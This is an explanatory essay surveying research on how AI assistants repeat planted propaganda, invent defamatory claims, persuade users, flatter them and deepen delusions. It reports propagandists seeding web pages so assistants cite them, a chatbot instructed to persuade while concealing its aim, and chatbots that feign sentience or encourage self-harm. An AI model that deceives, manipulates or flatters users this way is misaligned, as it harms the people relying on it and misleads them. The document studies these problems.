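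The EBU's questions are closer to ordinary use, but journalists still chose them. A proper estimate would require checking the claims in a random sample of real conversations, and the companies hold those records.

Audits can also change what they measure. After NPR shared its results, Google said it had already updated some of the responses, and the failed queries NPR sent to Microsoft stopped producing an AI summary. Later users who ask those questions won't see the old answers, which is an example of the correction in the arithmetic above. Researchers who reuse published questions may therefore record an improvement that doesn't extend to new ones.

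### Pages planted for assistants to find

An assistant that searches the web can repeat a falsehood that wasn't in its training data. A propagandist first publishes a claim on many pages, preferably about a subject on which little else has been written. When a user asks about it, the assistant's search returns some of those pages because they closely match the question. If the model writes its answer from them without weighing their reliability, it repeats the claim in its own words, perhaps with a citation that looks like any other. Planted pages can also end up in the training data for later models.

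The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, a group of websites run from Moscow. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to American Sunlight Project figures cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard concluded that the network aims to influence chatbots' answers more than to persuade readers directly. A page that no person reads can therefore still be useful to its publisher, whereas an unread social media post does almost no harm.

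Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, measured how often chat assistants cite sources with low credibility. They selected 100 fact-checked claims on subjects including health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. They asked Perplexity, Qwen Chat and ChatGPT with two different models about each claim, posing both as a fact-checker and as someone who already believed it. Depending on the assistant, between 0.7% and 2.3% of the cited sources that had a credibility rating were rated low. In answers about the war in Ukraine, the assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets.

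Even if disinformation sites make up a small share of sources, they can affect many answers. ChatGPT running GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, and 15% of its conversations included at least one disinformation site. For Perplexity, which cited about six, the figure was 3.5%. An answer may cite a propaganda site in order to rebut it, and almost 90% of ChatGPT's conversations also cited a fact-checking site. The wording of the question made little difference. With GPT-4o, the share of low-credibility sources was 1.8% for the fact-checker and 2.7% for the believer, a difference within the margin of error.

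Two chatbots answered similar questions about Taiwan differently. Chinese state media and allied sites had claimed that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. When NewsGuard asked in Mandarin how many had signed, Microsoft's Copilot cited an article on AmigoNews.net, which the French government had identified as part of a network of 13 fake news sites. When NPR and NewsGuard asked a similar question in English, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

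Language may explain part of such differences. NPR describes a recent study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. The researchers attributed this to state control over Chinese-language media. A government that controls most of what people publish in a language can influence models' answers without planting material for that purpose.

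Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources are plentiful and good ones are scarce. He and others also found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data. A fact-check in a model's training data or search results can improve answers for people who never read it, whereas a fact-check on a social media platform helps only the people who see it, for example through a label on the post.

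Planted pages affect ordinary search engines as well as assistants. In NPR's audit, AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. An assistant also writes a conclusion, which helps when the model identifies a source as suspect. Otherwise, the conclusion can remove clues, such as an unfamiliar web address, that might have warned a reader. The citations are not always dependable. In a Washington University in St. Louis study cited by NPR, about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the sources listed.

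### Whether assistants can make rumours spread

The philosophers Krueger and Osler (2025) argue in *AI Gossip* that chatbots can make rumours spread, although an ordinary answer goes to only one person. They define gossip as something a speaker tells a hearer about an absent person that is not common knowledge and usually judges the person badly. They argue that a chatbot's answer can fit this definition even though the chatbot has no feelings or motives.

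Their main example is Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter. In 2023 he published an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, and Microsoft then restricted the chatbot. Friends and readers later sent him screenshots of hostile answers about him from other companies' chatbots. Gemini accused him of sensationalism, and a long answer from Meta's Llama 3 ended with "I hate Kevin Roose". AI researchers thought online discussion of the episode had probably entered these models' training data.

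Krueger and Osler call this bot-to-bot gossip, and worry that it can grow more extreme because no person is there to find it implausible. The Roose case is weak evidence for that. If the researchers' explanation is right, the models learned from public pages, many of which people wrote. Krueger and Osler can say only that, as far as they know, nobody had made the same accusations first. The case also doesn't show a claim becoming more exaggerated as it passed from one model to the next.

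Their argument about bot-to-user gossip is stronger. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery and that the law professor Jonathan Turley had been accused of groping students on a trip to Alaska. For the claim about Turley, it cited a *Washington Post* article that does not exist. Claims like these can do damage without going viral. If an employer asks a model about a job applicant, the applicant may lose the job because of a single false answer and never find out why. If several employers ask the same model, each may get a similar answer without speaking to the others.

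An assistant that only answers in private can still start a rumour, although it usually depends on people to pass it on. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 1% of the 50,000 people who received bad advice about fasting post it publicly. If each of the 500 posts has 100 first viewers and each view leads to 0.8 further views, the posts gather 500 × 100/(1 − 0.8), or 250,000 views. Most exposures to the assistant's mistake would then happen on platforms. Correcting the model would not remove those posts, and another assistant might later find them in a search.

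### Correcting false beliefs

The same features that let an assistant mislead people individually also let it correct them, since it can address each person's reasons for believing something for as long as they keep talking to it. In NPR's audit, chatbots debunked foreign propaganda about three-quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, said that a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine "would be ecstatic". He also finds that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually improves its answer.

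Experiments suggest that such answers can change minds. In the best-known one, which FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Just Asking Questions*, Costello and colleagues had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it at length with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted more than two months. Ordinary products may not behave like the chatbot in that experiment. In November 2024, FitzGerald and colleagues posed as a casually curious user and asked seven chatbot versions about nine conspiracy theories. The safeguards varied widely between products, and companies seemed to have focused most on racist theories and on national traumas such as 9/11.

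A newer experiment, reported in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026), found smaller and shorter-lived benefits. It showed about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore real photographs with false captions. Participants received either no correction, links, a written explanation, or a conversation with a fact-checking chatbot that asked them questions before giving its verdict. The chatbot produced the largest immediate improvement in telling true claims from false ones, but the gain was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. All three kinds of correction made people slightly less willing to share false claims.

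A week later, the participants judged claims without help, and none of the advantages remained. The chatbot group's performance had declined relative to that of people who received no correction, most sharply in India and Singapore. In India this happened even on claims the chatbot had never discussed. Jaidka and colleagues suspect that people learned to trust the chatbot's verdict but not how to check a claim themselves. They also cite an earlier experiment with 894 people in the United States and India. Participants who got political information from a chatbot felt better informed than those who read the same content as a list, but were worse at recognising misinformation.

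Costello and colleagues measured belief in the theory each person had discussed, while Jaidka and colleagues tested whether people could later judge claims on their own, so both sets of findings can be true. An assistant may talk someone out of a particular belief, with an effect that lasts for months, without making them better at spotting the next false claim. Someone who relies on the assistant will have to ask it again and depend on that answer being right too.

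## Persuasion by conversation and by broadcast message

A chatbot that can talk someone out of a conspiracy theory may also be able to talk people into supporting a policy or giving money, without telling them anything false. How many people it persuades depends on how many receive its message and how many of those accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) takes these two steps from the political scientist John Zaller.

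Broadcast messages, such as television advertisements and promoted posts, are good at reaching people because nobody has to agree to see them. A conversation can be more persuasive because it can respond to a person's own objections, but that person has to be willing to talk.

Suppose a campaign wants to win support for a higher minimum wage among a million people. An advertisement reaches 60% of them and changes the minds of 1 in 100 who see it, so it persuades 1,000,000 × 0.60 × 0.01 = 6,000 people. A chatbot changes the minds of 10 in 100 people who talk to it, but only 3% of the million do, so it persuades 1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.10 = 3,000. The chatbot is ten times as persuasive per person but persuades half as many people. It would match the advertisement if 6% of the million talked to it, or if 3% did and it changed the minds of 20 in 100 of them.

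These numbers are invented, but Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that reach usually matters more in practice too. Some content reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

### Persuading someone who is already listening

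Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only the second step, because they pay people to take part. In three such experiments, described in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talk to one of 19 models that argued for one side, and then rate the statement again. The preprint reports 76,977 participants and the published version reports 42,357, so some people probably took part more than once.

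In two of the experiments, some participants instead read a 200-word message written by the same model. Conversation moved opinions further than the message did, by 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the message moved people by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

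A shift of 10 points is an average movement along the scale and doesn't mean that 10 people in 100 changed sides. The comparison also shows how much a fixed text can shift opinion by itself. If 50% more people read the message than had the conversation, the total movement in opinion would be about the same.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to individuals, a common worry about AI persuasion, made little difference. They tried several methods, including training models on participants' initial views and nine facts about them, such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence had a larger effect, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points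 of extra persuasion.

Many of the additional claims were wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average. But the errors did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because a model pushed to make many claims runs out of accurate ones.

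Training the open models for persuasion also made their claims slightly less accurate. The researchers built a second model that predicted how persuasive each possible reply would be, and had the chatbot send the highest-rated of at least 12 candidates. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign that wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need access to the largest models, and can avoid whatever restrictions their makers impose.

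### AI against expert persuaders

Until recently, it was unclear whether AI was more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, with much stronger human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

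The first three experiments measured attitudes to ten British policy questions. The table gives the average movement towards the persuader's side, compared with a control group that discussed something non-political.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice, and typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
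| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Four rounds of competition, starting with 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, practising against the AI and studying its replies | 9.7 |
| AI | An instruction to persuade with information | About 12.9 |

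The AI outperformed the elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters could win prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the persuader's group.

Coaching narrowed the gap, but the AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points in the experiment where they competed directly. The researchers also tested a version of the AI limited to roughly a debater's length and speed, with replies of about 50 words after a delay of about a minute and a half. The difference between this version and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

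The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write. Without the restrictions, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, so a typical conversation contained about 1,900 words from the AI and around 37 checkable claims, compared with about 12 claims from the slowed version. Participants also rated the slowed version's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

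Some of the 41% and 52% advantages of conversations over 200-word messages may therefore have come from the amount of text people read, not from the chatbot's ability to respond to them. A long article could contain as many claims, but fewer people might finish it than would read replies to their own questions.

Whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relationship to the share of the partner's claims that were false. In a public debate, an opponent or a journalist might catch false claims, but nobody else was present in these conversations.

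The effects had also faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A lasting shift of about two points could matter in a close contest, but the immediate effect, which is more than six times as large, attracts the most attention.

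The setting may have favoured the AI in some ways. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, and they were writing to strangers, so they couldn't draw on an existing relationship or on their voice and presence. A friend or family doctor might be more persuasive than a champion debater.

### Changing minds and prompting action

A campaign may care more about whether people act than whether they agree with it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions on eight causes, including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates. The experiments involved 14,779 British adults and models including GPT-4.1, Claude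 Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Talking to the AI about a petition made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second, compared with talking to an AI about a neutral topic. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving information about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model combine all the others, including emotional appeals and help with planning when and how to act, raised signing by 23.7 points.

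One reason may be that the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes changed most among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. Information that persuades a sceptic may do little for a supporter who just needs a reason to act now.

The researchers found no significant correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing. This is limited evidence that the two are unrelated, because the researchers could compare only 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and eight in the second. With so few, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The reversal in the ranking of the information strategy is more informative.

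The study of expert persuaders also measured donations. Participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants another bonus, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. The lack of a detectable later effect hardly matters for a petition or a single donation, since the campaign already has the signature or the money.

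### Getting people to talk

Chen and colleagues tried to measure both steps. For the second step, they ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people in total. In the first experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to some participants that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, while others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for the same policy. The second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage.

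The chatbots and the videos were about equally persuasive to people who used or watched them. In the first experiment, each immediately raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

To study the first step, the researchers paid for advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. They spent about $200 and got 55 conversations. Including the cost of running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. If 5% of these conversations produced a lasting change of opinion, as in the survey, each persuaded voter would cost $3.68/0.05, or about $74. Offering people $1 to take part reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website that pays people to complete surveys, reduced it to $48. The estimate for ordinary YouTube advertisements was $100.

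That comparison depends heavily on the assumption that advertisements would keep only 1% of the effect they had in a survey, while chatbots would keep all of theirs. The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts, whom the researchers asked how much of an advertisement's effect would survive in the real world, where people pay less attention. With the median estimate of 14%, the cost of persuading a voter through YouTube would fall from $100 to about $7. Advertisements would be cheaper than even the $48 conversations if they kept just over 2% of their effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated how well chatbots would do, and their figures don't establish which method costs less.

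Their evidence on scale is firmer, because it comes from an actual attempt to recruit people. Seventy-three of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1 sent the chatbot at least two messages, a take-up rate of 0.9%. With that rate in the example above, the chatbot would persuade 900 people, while the advertisement would persuade 6,000. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, whereas YouTube estimated that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people.

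Chatbots have since become better at the second step. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, which used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, conversation raised support for the immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points and a campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. The minimum wage comparison is less reliable because the video failed to play and the researchers adjusted a result from their earlier study instead.

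Better models may not explain the whole improvement. The chatbots also had different instructions, and the typical one wrote 614 words in a conversation, more than twice as many as in the earlier experiments. The researchers did not repeat the cost estimates. The estimated cost of persuading a voter by chatbot would fall by about a third if the lasting effect had grown as much as the immediate one, but the researchers measured opinions only immediately after the conversation.

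The newer results also cast some doubt on the importance of facts. In the second experiment, instructing the models to use information raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 points to 20.3 but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0, which suggests that advice on how to make one model persuasive may fail with another. Chen and colleagues also found no link between how heavily a chatbot relied on named sources and numbers and how far it moved people. They used a rating of each conversation rather than a count of claims, so this result does not directly contradict the finding about volume.

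Campaigns may also find better ways to start conversations. They already send billions of text messages in an American election cycle. According to the study of expert persuaders, some reportedly use AI to continue the conversation when people reply. These campaigns don't need to lure anyone to a separate website, but the recipient still has to answer.

### When people already use the assistant

A company whose assistant people already consult every day doesn't have to buy an advertisement or persuade anyone to start talking. If its model's answers lean towards one side of an issue, the slant reaches people who asked for something else, such as help with an essay or an explanation of a news story.

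If 40% of the million people in the earlier example asked an assistant something related to the minimum wage over a year, slanted answers would need to change the minds of 1.5 in 100 of them to match the advertisement, since 0.40 × 0.015 = 0.60 × 0.01. If only 10% asked, which is the share of people worldwide who use chatbots for news, the answers would need to persuade 6 in 100. Both figures are well below the 20 in 100 that the campaign's chatbot needed to persuade when 3% of people used it.

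Several experiments suggest that slanted answers can have such effects, although the slant was more deliberate in some than in others. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes the most overtly partisan case, in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes. *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (UW News, 2025) reports that deliberately biased chatbots often tried to persuade people by reframing the topic. That research involved 299 Republicans and Democrats and included little-known issues such as covenant marriage, according to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*. People with no settled view on an issue may be easier to move than committed voters.

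Chatbots can also influence decisions through framing, without open advocacy. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change American defence spending with the help of either a neutral chatbot or one that framed the subject around particular values. People who used the value-framed chatbots made significantly different budget choices, although the researchers controlled the content and the chatbots did not rely on misinformation or overt partisanship.

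The slant does not have to be intentional. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which summaries of historical events, like those popular chatbots give in reply to simple questions, shifted readers' social and political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the summaries could do this even when they were factually accurate, as the letter writer's stories were.

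Daily use could also offset the fading that the follow-up surveys found. Suppose each slanted answer moves someone by one point and 40% of the effect remains a month later. With one such answer a month, the total effect just after each new answer approaches 1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 points. This assumes that later answers work as well as the first, which may be wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for further research. The effects of repeated advertisements can accumulate in the same way, but a rival can buy advertisements too.

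A rival has no such opportunity inside someone else's assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if two opposing campaigns could use the same model on equal terms, its maker could favour one by deciding which positions the model will argue for. Buying more access would not help the other side. The effect of any slant also depends on what people would otherwise have read, which might have been more one-sided.

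### Disclosing the intent to persuade

One response is to warn people. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure users know when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether such a notice makes people harder to persuade. In the study, 1,500 British adults discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot running GPT-5.6, instructed to persuade with facts and to hide that goal.

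All participants talked to the same chatbot, but they saw different notices. One group saw none, and its opinions moved by 12.6 points. A second group saw a prominent AI label before and during the conversation, and its opinions moved by 13.1 points, a difference too small to matter. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose, and its opinions moved by 6.3 points.

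The plain label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, correctly said so afterwards. The fuller notice explained what the chatbot was trying to do. People who saw it argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. They did not leave early, so a shorter conversation cannot explain the smaller effect.

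The experiment cannshow which part of the notice mattered. People may become more suspicious on learning that a chatbot was told to hide its aims than on learning that it supports a higher minimum wage, and an honest campaign would have no such instruction to disclose. The effect might also weaken as people get used to the notices. Because participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, the result covers only the second step of persuasion.

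A notice could also discourage people from starting a conversation. In the example at the start of this section, halving the chatbot's effect would reduce the number of people persuaded from 3,000 to 1,500, and halving take-up as well would reduce it to 750. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain to judge descriptions of campaign outreach. People thought less of openly persuasive outreach than of informational outreach, and less of AI chatbots than of human campaigners. But using AI did not clearly make them less willing to take part, and an openly persuasive aim clearly did so only in Britain. Participants were reacting to descriptions, so their answers may not predict what people do when they receive a message.

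A separate EU regulation already requires something like the fuller notice for political advertisements, which must be labelled as political and name their sponsor. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest this as a better model for persuasive chatbots than a label that only identifies them as AI. They add that the rules would have to be binding and open to audit, because a campaign could misdescribe its chatbot's purpose.

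This approach suits a campaign that has written instructions for its chatbot. It is harder to apply to a general assistant whose slant comes from training, since there may be no instruction to quote and, as in the Yale study, no intention to persuade. To give users a useful notice, the company would instead have to measure which way the model's answers tend to lean and tell them the result.

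## Harm to the person in the conversation

The persuasion experiments measured how far a chatbot could move people away from their views, but an assistant can also do harm by agreeing with them. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It can do harm without an audience because it usually harms the user, as do emotional dependence, reinforced delusions and poor replies to someone in crisis.

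### How agreement builds up

Suppose a man on the second day of a fast for his migraine complains to an assistant that his wife keeps urging him to eat. The assistant has only his side of the quarrel, and neither his wife nor a friend who knows them both is there to disagree. If it replies that he deserves more support, he may complain about her further. The model writes each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier sympathy, so changing course becomes harder. If the product has memory, some of this may carry over into a new conversation the following week.

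Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows parts of this process. The company searched a random sample of Claude conversations and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total, and therefore about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 = 3%, out of 9%).

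Users pushed back on Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user did not. Pushback may not explain the whole difference, since people may push back most on questions that have no clear answer.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for more serious problems in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They used Claude to rate each conversation's potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot. The potential was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations.

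The most common cause of distortion was Claude agreeing with what the user already believed, rather than inventing facts. Users often prompted this by asking for confirmation and then building on it, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. Some users later reported acting on the result. Several had sent personal messages that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

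### What other people add on platforms

Most personal harms linked to social media depend on other people. Harassment requires a harasser, and social comparison requires other people's posts. Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, cite research linking social comparison to depressive symptoms, and excessive use of social media to loneliness, depression and isolation. The links with excessive use could run in either direction, because lonely people may also spend more time scrolling. Even compulsive scrolling, which no particular person causes, relies mostly on material from other people.

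Other people can also interrupt a harm. If the fasting man posted his complaint publicly, a commenter might tell him to see a doctor, a friend might call his wife, and the platform could suspend anyone who harassed him. In a private conversation with an assistant, there is no harasser to suspend, and his friends see nothing unless he shows them. But other people can sometimes make the harm worse. A group of committed fasters might encourage him more warmly than any assistant would, and strangers might mock him, which an assistant is unlikely to do.

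Some harms occur in both settings. Chandra and colleagues surveyed 283 people who had experienced both mental health problems and a bad interaction with a chatbot. One participant sent a chatbot a photograph and received unsolicited advice about changing their appearance, which could hurt someone in much the same way as a cruel comment under a post. Of the 290 incidents they analysed, 51% interfered with the person's daily activities, and 7.6% had effects that lasted a year or more. The survey recruited only people who had had a bad experience, so it can't show how common such experiences are.

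### The experiments on sycophancy

The best-known study of sycophancy, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The study used another model to classify replies by whether they endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

The researchers tested the models on three kinds of prompt. The first was 3,027 general requests for advice. The second was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was zero by design. The models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The third was 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature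 onto a document, and the models endorsed 47% of those.

The 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points, not a ratio. Human advisers endorsed 39% of the actions in the general requests, and the paper describes the models' 48% lead as a difference from that baseline. A ratio can't be calculated for the Reddit posts because the human rate was zero. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the general requests, a larger difference than readers would probably infer from "49% more often".

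The human advisers were mostly strangers with no friendship to protect, either Reddit users whose replies other users had voted to the top or professional advice columnists. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used judgements from paid crowdworkers instead, but the crowdworkers were strangers too.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

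After the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the critical one. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received critical ones. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to return for advice.

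In the second experiment, participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed an AI had written it, but the reply affected both groups' judgement about equally. As in the persuasion study that tested a plain AI label, knowing the source did little to protect people.

None of the experiments included a neutral reply, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. The results therefore measure the difference between the effects of endorsement and criticism. They don't show how much of that difference came from the endorsing chatbot making people more self-righteous and how much from the critical one making them more apologetic.

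The much lower rate Anthropic reported is consistent with the study. Anthropic sampled ordinary requests for guidance and used newer models and a different definition, while many of Cheng and colleagues' prompts described behaviour that an adviser ought to criticise. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in tests on relationship advice.

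### Dependence and delusion

OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment to an assistant that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Wanting to talk to an assistant again is not in itself a sign of dependence. A paper in *JMIR Mental Health*, described in Futurism's *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (2026), links emotional relationships with chatbots to "addiction-like attachment" and worsening symptoms, but also to short-term reductions in loneliness. The same conversations may have both effects, since a person who feels better after each one has a reason to return.

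A person's mood during a conversation is a poor test of whether the conversation helps them. Anthropic found that people usually became more positive during conversations where they sought support or companionship, and took this as a sign that Claude does not reinforce negative patterns. But flattery can also improve someone's mood, and a person with a grandiose delusion may be delighted to hear that it is true.

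*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the content of chat logs from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, by their own account or their family's. The logs contained 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' labels almost as well as the researchers' labels matched one another.

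More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to continue much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. These messages may have prolonged the conversations, or people already deeply involved may have been more likely to send and receive them.

One participant wrote at length as a prophet and tried to found a church. Another came to believe that the chatbot was sentient and that its makers were committing genocide. This participant died by suicide during a conversation with the chatbot. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots usually acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm. The chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users disclosed them.

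In some cases, users suffer distress but no physical injury. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* covers ChatGPT users who describe delusions that caused them such distress, including the woman in the headline.

Moore and colleagues chose their participants because something had gone badly wrong, and excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The 80% figure therefore describes harmful conversations, not how often ordinary ones become harmful. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these conversations were more sycophantic than others.

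Medical records give a better idea of how rare such cases are. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of records at a large medical centre. The review linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients, and suggested that people in a first episode might be the most vulnerable. Records like these miss people who never seek treatment and patients whose clinicians don't write down their chatbot use. It is also hard to tell from them whether a chatbot worsened someone's illness or the illness led the person to use a chatbot more.

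### Replies to people in crisis

A crisis may become apparent only gradually, so single messages are a poor test of how an assistant will respond. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. The older Opus 4.1 did almost as well on single messages, at 97.2%, but responded appropriately in only 56% of the longer conversations.

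Length does not explain the whole drop, because the longer tests also checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered help without being overbearing. Even clinicians disagree about what a good reply looks like. Experts who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI reached the same conclusion between 71% and 77% of the time.

Warning signs can also be spread over several conversations that each look harmless alone. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), ChatGPT can now use short, temporary notes about earlier signs of serious risk. Memory of earlier conversations can therefore help an assistant recognise an emergency, although it can also let the assistant return to a user's delusion.

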